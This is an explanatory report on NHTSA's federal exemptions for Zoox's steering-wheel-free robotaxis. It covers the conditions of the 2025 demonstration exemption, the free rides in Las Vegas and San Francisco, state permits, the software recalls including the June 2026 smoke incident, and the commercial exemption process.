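NHTSA granted Zoox's exemption under the expanded AVEP. The agency's letter to Zoox carries the file number AVEP 2025-0015, and its announcement called the decision the first exemption for American-built vehicles under that program. AV STEP was only a proposal in August 2025 and never took effect. The two programs have been confused because their names are similar and both rely on section 30114(a). Safe Self Drive's *AV STEP 2026* (2026), a blog post, describes AV STEP as already shaping federal oversight and cites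 the first robotaxi exemption as a sign that NHTSA had moved "from proposal to action".

### Who else has used the program

Zoox is the only company that NHTSA has named as a user of the domestic program. In a report to Congress covering the second half of 2025, NHTSA (2026) mentioned no other. (The report also dates the expansion to August 2025, the month of Zoox's exemption, instead of April.)

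Zoox may not be the only company with an exemption for US-built vehicles. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA wrote that it had "received and granted" requests, in the plural, for US-built ADS vehicles, but it cited only Zoox as an example. Sidley likewise wrote of exemptions for domestic "companies" without naming any. Imports still account for nearly all the known activity. More than 110 of the imported vehicles in NHTSA's count received their exemptions in 2025, the year the agency opened the program to domestic vehicles.

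Tesla was an obvious candidate for the expanded program, but AVEP would have been of limited use for the company's robotaxi plan because it covers individual vehicles in non-commercial research or demonstrations. When NHTSA announced the change, Transport Topics' *NHTSA Takes Initial Steps to Boost Self-Driving Vehicles* reported that Tesla planned to start mass-producing robotaxis without driver controls the following year. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had called in 2024 for a federal approval process for autonomous vehicles. Tesla has not requested an exemption for the Cybercab.

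## What the August 2025 exemption allowed and forbade

NHTSA granted Zoox's demonstration exemption in a ten-page letter with 28 numbered conditions. The exemption let the company carry members of the public in listed vehicles, in three places, for one year. Many of the conditions required Zoox to run its service as it had described it to the agency. Condition 14 made this a general rule: Zoox needed permission for any operation that departed from the description in its application, and it had to give the agency at least 45 days to respond to a request for a change.

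### Vehicles, places and dates

The permission covered only the individual vehicles listed in an appendix to the letter. If Zoox built another car to the same design, it had to ask NHTSA again before driving it on a public road. The agency normally limits demonstration exemptions to vehicles that already exist, according to its AV STEP proposal (Federal Register, 2025).

The letter therefore had no annual production limit. The figure of 2,500 vehicles a year comes from Zoox's later application for a commercial exemption, which NHTSA put out for comment in *Zoox* (2026).

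At first, NHTSA allowed no more than 50 of the listed cars on the road at any one time. The cap applied until Zoox had submitted a report on one full month of operation, supplied certain metrics for August, and met with the agency to discuss the report. Monthly reports were due on the 15th of the following month. On that schedule, NHTSA could not have lifted the cap before mid-September 2025, or before mid-October if "one full month" meant a calendar month that began after the grant.

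To go beyond 50 vehicles, Zoox had to "reasonably" consider NHTSA's feedback, but the condition did not require it to follow that feedback or get the agency's approval. The cap suggests that the list, which NHTSA withheld, had more than 50 vehicles, since a shorter list would have made the cap pointless. The agency's investigation had covered 64 cars, including the 2023 models that Zoox had taken off public roads. If the list contained only cars from the investigation, it had at most 64 entries.

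The three places were Foster City, where Zoox has its headquarters, San Francisco, and Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. The cars could use only the routes and areas listed in a second appendix. NHTSA also restricted them to roads with posted speed limits of up to 40 mph in Foster City, 25 mph in San Francisco and 45 mph in Clark County, and they could never exceed the posted limit. In practice, these restrictions kept the cars off freeways. Zoox had told NHTSA that it eventually wanted to extend the demonstration to Austin and Miami, but the letter did not include either city.

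Zoox had asked for at least 52 weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 4 August 2026. Within 15 days of that date, the company had to prove that it had exported or destroyed the cars, or certify that it would keep them off public roads. Without further permission, it would have had to withdraw its whole fleet. According to NHTSA, the commercial exemption took effect on 31 July 2026, four days before the 2025 exemption expired.

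### Supervision, weather and passengers

The cars could run only while a trained remote assistant was on duty. NHTSA required this person to be attentive at all times and ready to make any car stop, stay stopped or pull over. The assistants, whom Zoox calls "TeleGuidance tacticians", had to be Zoox employees.

Zoox could use remote driving only to recover or reposition a car, or for other short operations in the field, which the company calls "Rovebot operation". It could not have a person remotely steer a car through an ordinary passenger trip. This condition made the demonstration a test of the ADS, because Zoox could not fall back on human drivers whenever traffic became difficult.

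NHTSA required Zoox to have staff available to go to any car while the service was running. An employee cannot simply get into a stalled Zoox car and drive it away, so the staff had to have a means of taking control of the car and moving it to safety. The agency also required a horn that the automated driving system or a remote assistant could sound, audible from at least 200 feet.

NHTSA barred operation in heavy rain, snow, sleet, freezing rain or hail, and in heavy fog, haze or smoke. It set a limit of 25 mph for steady winds and repeated gusts. The cars had to stay off flooded, icy or very wet roads, and off roads hidden under sand, gravel, large puddles or piles of leaves. If the weather changed suddenly during a trip, a car could depart from these limits or its approved route, but only as far as necessary to react safely.

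A weather limit works only if the car, or someone supervising it, detects the weather. Roy (2026) reported for Reuters that Zoox later recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles to update the software because they might not detect heavy smoke, particularly at active emergencies. Zoox could therefore have broken the smoke condition without the car detecting the smoke.

The software conditions were less clear. NHTSA set a minimum version and allowed later ones with at least the same level of ADS functionality, so Zoox did not need approval for every update. But condition 14 also required permission for changes in a vehicle's capabilities, and NHTSA wanted that term "broadly construed". Zoox could presumably release an update that fixed a fault at once, but might have needed permission for one that added a new maneuver. NHTSA did not explain how to tell which updates needed permission.

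Passengers had to be at least eight years old, and anyone under 18 needed an adult companion. NHTSA took these limits from Zoox's terms of service, which the company could otherwise have changed on its own. Every seat needed a seat belt. Zoox had to tell riders before they boarded that the car was part of a demonstration and had an exemption from the safety standards. A notice inside the car repeated the demonstration warning and told riders to fasten their belts.

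In its request, Zoox had described a service for "a select, invited group of prospective riders". NHTSA described it more broadly, as a service for members of the public. Apart from the age limits, the agency did not restrict who could ride or how many people Zoox could carry.

### The ban on fares

Under condition 2, Zoox could not sell the cars or transfer them to anyone else without NHTSA's authorization. It also could not use them to provide transportation "in exchange for revenue-generating fares". NHTSA's examples of such fares were fares that Zoox keeps, subscription fees for delivering goods, and delivery fees included in the price of goods. The last two have little to do with a car built for passengers. NHTSA probably reused wording from earlier exemptions, since it had usually imposed similar bans on imported vehicles, including ones that carried goods.

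The condition was broader than the one Zoox had proposed. Zoox had offered to take no revenue "directly from customer fares through the Zoox mobile application", which might have left it free to collect fares some other way. NHTSA removed that possibility by dropping the reference to the app.

The condition did not ban every kind of income. It does not mention advertising inside the car or payments from a hotel for bringing guests to its door, and neither is obviously a fare. It is also unclear whether Zoox could have charged riders and given all the money to charity, because the condition's example refers to fares that the company retains. Any such arrangement would still have had to comply with condition 14.

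To support its point that section 30114 does not expressly prohibit commercial activity, Zoox cited NHTSA's 1995 reply to Green Motorworks, a California company. The company wanted to import 12 small electric cars, called City Bees, to test how useful such cars would be to commuters on Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART). It planned to lease them to BART, but NHTSA's import rules prohibited leasing.

John Womack, the agency's acting chief counsel, waived the prohibition on leasing. He wrote that it was "not required by statute" and that the agency had adopted it to stop importers from using the exemption as a cover for other activities. He added that section 30114 "imposes no limitations on the agency's exemption authority", which Zoox quoted thirty years later.

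The precedent helps Zoox, but it is weaker than the quotation suggests. In his next sentence, Womack described the power as one to admit noncompliant vehicles "for certain purposes", so the statute's list of purposes still limited it. The circumstances also differed. Several public agencies were paying for the trial, the cars apparently met every standard except the one on automatic restraints, and the commercial use was leasing a dozen cars to a transit agency, not selling taxi rides to the public. Even so, the letter shows that NHTSA had treated a ban on one commercial use as its own rule and set it aside when it saw a good reason.

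NHTSA made the point more directly in its January 2025 AV STEP proposal, where it wrote that section 30114(a) "does not prohibit commercial activity, provided a statutory purpose is met". It described the usual ban on fares as a "bright line" set by NHTSA's own terms. In its April 2025 letter, NHTSA cited section 30114(a) in the same sentence as the phrase "non-commercial purposes", which could suggest that Congress had imposed the limit, but the word "non-commercial" does not appear in the provision.

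The structure of the Safety Act gives a good reason to stop a demonstration from growing into a large business, but it does not show that Congress meant to forbid every fare, and NHTSA did not read the law that way. The argument for reading a ban on fares into the Act is that a company running a full taxi business under a demonstration exemption could avoid the public comments, numerical limit and required findings that come with a commercial exemption.

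NHTSA therefore chose to impose the ban, under a statute that provides for terms the agency "decides are necessary". Zoox could have argued that a ban on fares is not necessary for demonstrating a taxi service and may even hinder it, since free rides cannot show whether anyone would pay. But that argument would have been hard for Zoox to make because it had volunteered not to charge fares through its app.

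### What Zoox had to report

NHTSA sorted events by urgency and gave each group its own deadline.

| Deadline | What Zoox had to report |
|---|---|
| One business day | Crashes and other significant contact with a person or object; any situation that caused an injury |
| 72 hours | A crash or injury in another country involving an identical or substantially similar Zoox vehicle |
| Five business days | Traffic citations; recovery of a car from a traffic lane by people not already on board; a car stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes; unexpected lane departures; any other situation in which a car posed a risk to someone's safety |
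| 15th of the following month | Unplanned ADS disengagements and system failures; unplanned human input; attempts to bring a car to a safe stop; connection losses of more than 15 seconds; hard braking or acceleration; miles driven by each car |
| 4 August each year | Whether each exempted car was still running on public roads and, if not, what Zoox had done with it |

Zoox also had to send NHTSA copies of its regular safety reports to state or local authorities within five business days of filing them.

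If a Zoox car scraped a parked van at walking pace on Friday 6 March 2026, leaving a dent but hurting nobody, Zoox would have to notify NHTSA by Monday 9 March, because contact that could damage property must be reported. It would also have to supply, as soon as practicable, video of the whole event, the status of the ADS before and during it, and any planned steps to prevent a repeat. Zoox would have to pass on any police report it obtained. It might also owe a second report under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles whether or not they have an exemption.

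Another car stops in a traffic lane for three minutes on Tuesday 10 March. If it cannot continue without outside assistance, Zoox has until Tuesday 17 March to notify the agency, because the stop exceeded two minutes. The condition does not apply if the car is waiting behind a delivery truck and then drives on by itself. NHTSA did not define "outside assistance", but guidance from a remote assistant probably qualifies. Zoox would also have to list that guidance as unplanned input in its monthly report.

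The following week, a car loses its connection to the fleet operations center for 20 seconds. Zoox reports this only in its monthly report, due on 15 April. It would not have to report a gap of 15 seconds or less. At 25 mph, a car travels about 730 feet in 20 seconds, and the remote assistant cannot tell it to stop during that time.

Later in the month a car brakes at more than 0.5 g, which reduces its speed by about 11 mph every second. (The threshold is lower if 95 percent of the car's or the ADS's maximum deceleration is less than 0.5 g.) Zoox would normally include this in the monthly report too, but it would have five business days to report the braking if the car had put a pedestrian at risk, and one business day if the braking injured a passenger.

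For each event in a monthly report, NHTSA wanted the time, location, weather, speed and software version. Zoox had to keep video of the event for at least four months but only had to send it if the agency asked. If Zoox counted the four months from the event itself, NHTSA would have had about two and a half months to request video of a 1 March event after receiving the report on 15 April.

The mileage figures let NHTSA calculate how often these events happened per mile. The letter did not provide for publishing any of the reports, so the public could not make the same calculation. NHTSA publishes the crash reports it receives under the Standing General Order, so the public might have learned about the scraped van that way, but probably not about the stuck car, the lost connection or the hard braking.

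### Changing or withdrawing the permission

NHTSA could "modify, suspend, or revoke" the permission "in its discretion and as appropriate". Its examples of reasons to do so were potential safety concerns and violations of the conditions. It did not promise Zoox advance notice, a hearing or time to correct a problem. It could also inspect any of the cars on request.

NHTSA could revoke Zoox's permission over a potential concern, whereas to force a recall of Waymo's compliant cars it would need a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. If the agency had revoked the permission, the ban in section 30112 would have kept Zoox's cars off public roads.

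NHTSA withheld the list of vehicles and the appendix on routes as confidential business information, so the public copy does not show which streets the cars could use. The agency also blacked out part of the service description, some of the limits on remote driving, the minimum software version and all of condition 8. In a closing note, it said the redacted terms included specific operating limits for remote operations. The public therefore cannot tell whether NHTSA limited how many cars one assistant could watch or how fast an employee could drive a car remotely.

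In condition 9, NHTSA redacted the description of the metrics that Zoox had to supply before it could run more than 50 cars. People in Las Vegas and San Francisco could know that the fleet might grow after a review, but not what the agency was measuring.

### Signs of later amendments

Zoox's operations seem to have grown beyond what the original letter covered before it expired. The recall that Roy reported covered 105 vehicles, far more than the 64 in NHTSA's investigation. Because the agency exempts vehicles that already exist, any that Zoox built after August 2025 would have needed further permission before using public roads. Some of the 105 may never have left private property, but NHTSA more likely exempted more vehicles.

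A Reuters photograph in Aletihad's *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis* (2026) shows a Zoox robotaxi on the streets of downtown Austin on 31 March 2026, which the original letter did not allow. Zoox had not opened a public service there, since Smart Cities Dive reported in July that Austin and Miami were the next two cities where it planned to offer rides. But the exemption limited where the cars could drive even without passengers, so Zoox would also have needed NHTSA's permission to drive in Austin.

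No amended letter appears to be public. NHTSA may have changed the August letter or issued separate letters for new vehicles and places. The "requests" for US-built vehicles that NHTSA reported granting may include later requests from Zoox. If the agency amended the terms for Austin, the public does not know what speed limits, routes or supervision it required there.

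## The free service in Las Vegas and San Francisco

Zoox opened its robotaxis to the public in Las Vegas on 10 September 2025, five weeks after NHTSA granted the demonstration exemption, and in San Francisco on 18 November. Rides stayed free in both cities through July 2026. During that time the fleet grew from about 50 cars to 105, and Zoox filed two recalls of its driving software.

### From five stops to four cities

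In Las Vegas, Zoox's employees took the first rides, according to TTNews' *Amazon’s Zoox Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*. When the public service began, people could book rides through Zoox's app, but only between five places on or near the Strip. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Zoox launches its Las Vegas robotaxi service* (2025) listed them as Resorts World, New York-New York, Luxor, Topgolf and Area 15. Jesse Levinson, Zoox's co-founder, told the newspaper that this was "the very first version" of the service. At that point, NHTSA's initial cap of 50 cars on the road at once still applied.

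Riders in San Francisco had to get off a waiting list before they could use the service. They could then travel anywhere within a service area that covered most of SoMa, the Mission and the Design District, according to the company announcement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Zoox Becomes 2nd (or 3rd?) Robotaxi Operator in San Francisco* (2025). Zoox admitted people based on their location and as it added cars, Insurance Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox Launches Robotaxi Rides in San Francisco* (2025) reported. The company would not say how many people were on the list or how many it would admit, but it hoped to drop the list in 2026, according to TechCrunch's *Zoox to begin offering robotaxi rides to public in San Francisco* (2025).

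On 24 March 2026 Zoox announced its largest expansion to that point. Sriram and Roy (2026) reported in *Zoox to Widen Robotaxi Footprint With San Francisco, Vegas Expansion* that the company planned to add denser San Francisco districts such as the Marina, Chinatown and the Embarcadero, and more hotels and entertainment venues along the Las Vegas Strip. It would also start driving its robotaxis in Austin and Miami, at first carrying only employees and their families and friends. Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, told Bloomberg News that the company chose cities by demand, weather, regulatory climate and the prospect of a viable business (*Zoox Plans to Expand Robotaxi Rides to Austin, Miami*).

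In its August 2025 letter, NHTSA counted anyone who did not work for Zoox as a member of the public, which would include employees' friends and relatives. If the agency kept that definition when it allowed the cars into Austin, Zoox had to tell them before they boarded that the car was part of a demonstration, just as it told tourists in Las Vegas.

The free service was still busy in its last days. *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light* (Funk and O'Neil, 2026) reports that at least a couple of people were waiting at most stops along the Strip on the afternoon of 30 July 2026. A visitor from Michigan said the ride was "kind of scary at first" but that she came to enjoy it. The projected wait kept changing, which made it hard to plan.

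### Riders, miles and cars

Zoox released its totals occasionally and in round numbers. The table's mileage for late 2025 comes from Electrek (2026), the November fleet size from TechCrunch, and the March totals from Sriram and Roy. Zoox gave the July fleet size in a recall report. The last two rows come from Funk and O'Neil and from Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026).

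| Date | Robotaxis | Driverless miles | Riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | – | More than 1 million | – |
| 18 November 2025 | About 50, in Las Vegas and San Francisco | – | – |
| 24 March 2026 | – | Nearly 2 million | More than 350,000 |
| 8 July 2026 | 105 on public roads | – | – |
| 31 July 2026 | – | – | More than half a million |
| 5 August 2026 | A little over 100 built | More than 3 million | Nearly 1 million, in four cities |

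Zoox did not carry over 400,000 people in five days, so the last two rider totals cannot both be current counts of the same thing. The lower figure may have been out of date, or it may be a count of people while the higher one is a count of passenger trips. Funk and O'Neil wrote that more than half a million "people" had ridden, and Axios wrote that the cars had carried nearly a million "riders", wording that fits either explanation.

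The mileage figures are more consistent. Zoox added at least a million miles between 24 March and 5 August, or more than 7,000 a day. That is about 70 miles a day for each of 105 cars, some of it presumably without passengers.

Waymo is far larger than Zoox. Axios reported that Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles in total and was providing about 500,000 trips a week in 11 cities. At that rate, Waymo provides about as many trips in two weeks as the total number of riders Zoox had carried in its public service.

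### Permission from Nevada and California

Zoox needed state permission as well as the federal exemption. Nevada regulators had authorized Zoox by the launch, but it was still waiting for their approval to charge fares, according to Asian Journal's *Zoox launches free, fully driverless robotaxi rides on the Las Vegas Strip*. Even with that approval, Zoox could not have charged fares, because NHTSA's exemption also barred them.

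The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, had given Zoox a pilot permit that allowed free rides. As of July 2026, Zoox still needed driverless deployment permits from both the CPUC and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to charge for rides, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*.

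The pilot permit also shows how the dispute over federal certification affected state law. The CPUC regulates Zoox as a charter-party carrier, a category that includes limousine companies, and its inspection rules are designed for ordinary cars. A driver must report on the condition of parts such as the horn, wipers and mirrors. Each vehicle must pass a 19-point inspection before it enters service and then every 12 months or 50,000 miles, whichever comes first, and the company must keep the records for three years. The 19 points include a muffler, which electric cars don't have, and a front seat adjuster, which Zoox's car doesn't need.

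On 19 December 2024, Zoox asked the CPUC to excuse it from inspecting equipment that its car lacked. The agency granted the request two days later, when it renewed the permit. In support of the request, Zoox had stated that the robotaxi "is certified to all applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards". NHTSA had by then been investigating that certification for 21 months.

After NHTSA exempted the car on 4 August 2025, Zoox could no longer base its state exemption on full federal compliance. The company spoke to CPUC staff on 7 August, and on 14 August it sent the agency an "updated request" that cited the federal exemption instead (Zoox, 2025). Its general counsel, Christopher Nalevanko, attested to the facts under penalty of perjury.

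Zoox argued that California excuses autonomous vehicles from having equipment such as wipers as long as they otherwise comply with federal regulations. It reasoned that a duty to inspect wipers applies only to a car that must have wipers and has them. Zoox also said the missing checks created no safety risk because it inspected each car by hand every day and monitored it continuously.

The argument is sensible for the muffler and the seat adjuster, but Zoox overstated it for the other equipment. It told the CPUC that the missing equipment, which included wipers and mirrors, was "not required by California or federal regulation". NHTSA had issued the exemption ten days earlier because it read the federal standards as requiring wipers and mirrors. Zoox's statement is accurate only if it means that no federal rule required them on an exempted car.

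Zoox also asked to leave the horn off the 19-point inspection because the car has no steering-wheel horn. But NHTSA's letter required each car to have a horn or other audible warning, so there was still a device to inspect, though not where the California checklist places it.

The CPUC's reply does not appear to be public. Zoox opened its San Francisco service to the public three months after the request and was still running it in July 2026, so the agency probably granted the new exemption or left the old one in place.

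### Crashes and recalls in 2025

Zoox filed five recalls between March 2025 and July 2026. All concerned the ADS software, and Zoox fixed each problem with an update. It had no customers to notify because it owns every car.

Some of the recalls also covered test cars, which are ordinary vehicles that Zoox has fitted with its ADS and runs with a safety driver. The robotaxis and test cars share software, so a fault in one could lead to a recall of both.

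| Recall filed | What happened | Type of car in the incident | Vehicles recalled | Software updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Motorcycles hit two cars that braked too hard, April 2024 | Converted test cars | 258 | July 2024 (test cars); November 2024 (robotaxis) |
| 1 May 2025 | Collision with a car, Las Vegas, 8 April | Robotaxi | 270, both types | 16–17 April 2025 |
| 22 May 2025 | Collision with an e-scooter, San Francisco, 8 May | Robotaxi | 270, both types | 21 May 2025 |
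| 22 December 2025 | 62 unnecessary lane crossings, August to December | A robotaxi in the first; not stated for the rest | 332, both types | 7 November and 19 December 2025 |
| 8 July 2026 | Car entered a fire scene, Las Vegas, 20 June | Robotaxi | 105 robotaxis | 15 July 2026 |

At least 200 of the 270 vehicles in the May 2025 recalls must have been converted cars rather than purpose-built robotaxis, because NHTSA's investigation of Zoox's certification, which ended that August, covered 64 purpose-built vehicles.

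The March 2025 recall ended a dispute over whether the software had a defect. In April 2024, a test car in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle hit it from behind. Four days later, another test car braked in San Francisco because it wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle passing between lanes, and the motorcycle hit it. NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24-015, on 10 May 2024. According to the chronology filed with NHTSA, Zoox maintained for months that the risk was too low for either problem to be a defect, and it said neither had occurred on a robotaxi. Zoox filed the recall "in light of NHTSA's position". *Ads software may cause unexpected hard braking* (2025) lists 258 vehicles in the recall.

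The collision on 8 April 2025 involved an empty robotaxi, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) records no injuries. At more than 40 mph, the ADS could place too much confidence in a wrong prediction. If a car crept out of a driveway and stopped, the ADS might predict that it would keep going and plan a path that left the robotaxi unable to avoid a crash. Zoox paused all its driverless cars that day and resumed two days later on slower roads. It returned to the faster Las Vegas routes after updating the software. Under the exemption that NHTSA granted in August, Clark County was the only one of the three areas where the robotaxis could legally exceed 40 mph.

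On 8 May an e-scooter rider struck a stopped, empty robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The software lost track of the rider, and the robotaxi began to move. It did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the software could lose track of a person lying next to the car when the car was stationary or moving at less than half a meter per second, about 1 mph. Zoox again paused all driverless operations, this time for 13 days.

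This second fault is arguably more worrying, because a driver whose car had just been hit by a scooter would know to look for the rider. Zoox reported that a separate system detects impacts and alerts its remote staff. That system did not prevent the car from moving on 8 May, though Zoox mentioned it only to explain why the risk did not arise at higher speeds.

The December recall is the only one from 2025 that arose under the exemption. On 26 August a robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox then searched its data and by 5 December had found 62 cases, a little over four a week, of its vehicles unnecessarily crossing a lane line at or near an intersection. None led to a collision. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists several causes: the software mislabeled double-parked vehicles, responded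 poorly to sudden route changes, and made errors when trying to avoid blocking an intersection.

Zoox discussed these events with NHTSA as they happened, but the public had no such notice. The exemption also required Zoox to report unexpected lane departures by the exempted cars within five business days. Zoox released a partial fix on 7 November, opened the San Francisco service 11 days later, and installed the remaining fix a month after that. The first public riders in San Francisco therefore rode in cars with a known fault that Zoox had only partly corrected.

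A company reports a crash under NHTSA's Standing General Order whether or not a defect caused it. It files a recall only when it or NHTSA identifies a safety defect, so a list of recalls may leave out some crashes.

### The fire scene in Las Vegas

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas drove into an emergency scene hidden by heavy smoke from a fire. The fire crew had not put cones around the scene. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a Zoox remote assistant. First responders afterwards set out cones that blocked two of the three lanes. Zoox identified no injuries and said it knew of no similar event.

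This account comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox filed on 8 July and revised on 16 July after fixing the software. The recall covered all 105 robotaxis on public roads, but not the converted test fleet, as TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* noted.

Zoox notified NHTSA on Thursday 25 June, as the Automated Vehicle Exemption Program required. Zoox described no contact or injury, so it had five business days to report the event, and it did so on the fourth, counting from Monday 22 June. If the car had struck a firefighter or a piece of equipment, the notice would have been due within one business day, on that Monday.

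Zoox's compliance with the smoke condition is more doubtful. The exemption barred the cars from operating in heavy smoke, and this car operated in it. NHTSA's exception for departures "necessary to react safely" covers the braking and the reversing, which got the car out of the smoke, but does not seem to cover driving into it. NHTSA does not appear to have publicly called the incident a violation, and it granted Zoox the commercial exemption 40 days later.

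The more serious question is how Zoox expected its cars to obey the ban on driving in heavy smoke. In the recall report, Zoox said the update improved the software's "existing capability of detecting and responding to heavy smoke". In a statement to Bloomberg, carried by TTNews, it said the update made the software better at recognizing emergency scenes by giving the cars "the ability to detect and respond to heavy smoke" in some situations. The first description implies that the cars could already detect heavy smoke to some extent, and the second implies that they could not. If the second is right, the ban had depended on people noticing the smoke and keeping the cars away. Zoox left the space for the cause blank in both versions of the report.

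After the collisions in April and May 2025, Zoox stopped all its driverless cars while it investigated, but it reported no such pause after the fire. According to NHTSA's revised report, Zoox strengthened its measures for avoiding active fires only after it decided on 7 July to issue a recall. If that is the full sequence, the fleet ran for 17 days with the same software and precautions as on the day of the incident. A pause would have been far more disruptive than in 2025 because Zoox was by then carrying thousands of passengers a day. The car that entered the fire scene was empty, but without a pause, another might have entered one with passengers aboard.

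Zoox also filed this recall before it had fixed the software, whereas it had filed each of its 2025 recalls after the update. NHTSA reminded Zoox in its acknowledgment, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), that a manufacturer may not introduce a vehicle with a reported defect into interstate commerce until it has fixed the defect. Zoox reported the defect on 8 July and released the update on 15 July. It did not say whether the cars kept running during that week. The rule may not have applied to them, because it is part of section 30112(a), from which NHTSA can exempt a demonstration vehicle.

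### NHTSA's warning about first responders

On 8 July, the day Zoox filed the recall, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, published a letter to all developers of driverless systems. NHTSA (2026) had found "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders". Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

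Morrison wrote that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" that no developer could have planned for, and he called a system's inability to deal with them a "functional insufficiency". He told developers to focus their resources on the problem at once and said NHTSA would meet with them by the end of the month to hear their solutions. He did not set a technical requirement or name a penalty, but he said NHTSA would keep using its enforcement powers against developers that did not address significant safety concerns.

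The letter doesn't name a company. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* suggests that the details point to Waymo, which has by far the most cars on the road. But Zoox's incident closely matches the letter, since its car drove into an active scene and failed to respond to smoke. NHTSA had known about the incident for almost two weeks.

Zoox's safety committee decided on the recall on 7 July, a day before Morrison's public warning letter, so the letter cannot have prompted the decision. The committee may well have known what NHTSA thought, because Zoox had been talking to the agency about the fire since late June. NHTSA published the recall documents on 17 July. Tolomia wrote that the recall followed Morrison's warning, which is true of the news coverage but not of Zoox's decision.

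### How much three million miles can show

Zoox has driven too few miles to show much about how often its cars have serious crashes, which are rare. More than 36,000 people a year die on US roads, according to a safety official quoted by Smart Cities Dive, and Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so there is about one death for every 90 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have a 97 percent chance of driving 3 million miles without a death, and a fleet ten times as dangerous would still have a 72 percent chance. A record with no deaths would therefore be almost no evidence that Zoox's cars are as safe as human drivers.

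For common crashes, 3 million miles is enough to detect a large difference from human drivers. Suppose human drivers on the same streets had three reportable crashes per million miles. A fleet that drove equally well would average nine crashes in 3 million miles, with only a 2 percent chance of three or fewer. If Zoox had three, that would be fairly good evidence that it was doing better than human drivers. But even if its true crash rate were two-thirds lower than the human rate, it would have about a one-in-three chance of having more than three crashes.

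The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made a comparison of this kind for Waymo in July 2026, using 50 million miles of Waymo's driving from 2021 through 2024 and 222 billion miles of human driving in the same four cities. Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than the human rate, as Lewinsky reported in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. Austin was an exception, which is a reason for caution about any total that combines cities. Zoox has driven mainly on the Strip and in central San Francisco, and good results there may not carry over to Miami.

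The IIHS warned that its findings might not apply to other robotaxi companies. Zoox's public service began after the study period, and its data would have been hard to use anyway. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their miles. Waymo is the only major operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The researchers still had to discard about a quarter of Waymo's reported crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or were not really crashes. They also had to exclude minor crashes that a human driver would probably not have reported.

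Zoox's rounded totals do not allow that kind of analysis because they do not show how many miles the cars drove in each city or month. NHTSA could do a better analysis with Zoox's monthly mileage reports, but it has not published them.

One smoke incident in about 3 million miles is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from one per 540,000 miles to one per 120 million. Miles are also a poor measure of this risk. A better one would be how often a robotaxi behaves badly when it encounters a fire, but Zoox has not said how many fires its cars have encountered.

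Even a small fleet can reveal software faults. All the robotaxis run the same automated driving system, so when one failed to recognize smoke in Las Vegas, the other 104 needed the update too. The e-scooter collision had also exposed a fault a year earlier. But fixing faults one at a time does not show how many remain, and a larger fleet will encounter rare situations more often.

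## How the application for a commercial exemption moved through NHTSA

Zoox applied for the commercial exemption on 22 August 2025, 18 days after it received the demonstration exemption and 19 days before it opened its Las Vegas service to the public. The application was pending for almost the whole period of free rides. NHTSA announced its approval on 30 July 2026, after 342 days. The agency had approved only one earlier application for a vehicle with an ADS, a decision that took 471 days.

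### What NHTSA has to find

Before NHTSA grants a commercial exemption under section 30113, it must find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and the objectives of the Safety Act, and that the application meets at least one of four "bases". The table draws on NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* (2026).

| Basis | What the applicant must show | Limits |
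|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | Compliance would cause substantial hardship, and the company has tried in good faith to comply | Only for small manufacturers, with output of up to 10,000 vehicles a year; three years |
| New safety feature | The feature is at least as safe as the standard it departs from | 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months; two years |
| Low-emission vehicle | The exemption would help develop or test the vehicle and would not unreasonably lower its safety | 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months; two years |
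| Equal overall safety | The whole vehicle is at least as safe as vehicles that comply | 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months; two years |

In making the public-interest finding, NHTSA can consider more than the vehicle itself. In its decision on Nuro's delivery vehicle, *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020), the agency wrote that it could consider the safety of the transportation system as a whole, innovation, the economy and the environment. NHTSA could therefore find a car safe enough and still refuse the exemption.

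The fourth basis requires that compliance "prevent the manufacturer from selling" a vehicle that is just as safe, but Zoox does not sell its cars. NHTSA therefore treats commercial deployment, including paid rides, as a sale. It interprets the limit of 2,500 vehicles "sold in the United States" in the same way. Otherwise, a company that kept all its cars could argue that it would never reach the limit.

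The limit applies to how many vehicles a manufacturer adds rather than to its total fleet, so a company could add up to 5,000 over two years. Zoox's fleet was far smaller than that.

The two-year limit applies to making vehicles. Cars built under an exemption remain subject to its terms for as long as they exist. If the manufacturer files a complete renewal application at least 60 days before the period ends, the exemption continues until NHTSA decides. Zoox's exemption runs through 31 July 2028, so the company would need to apply by 1 June.

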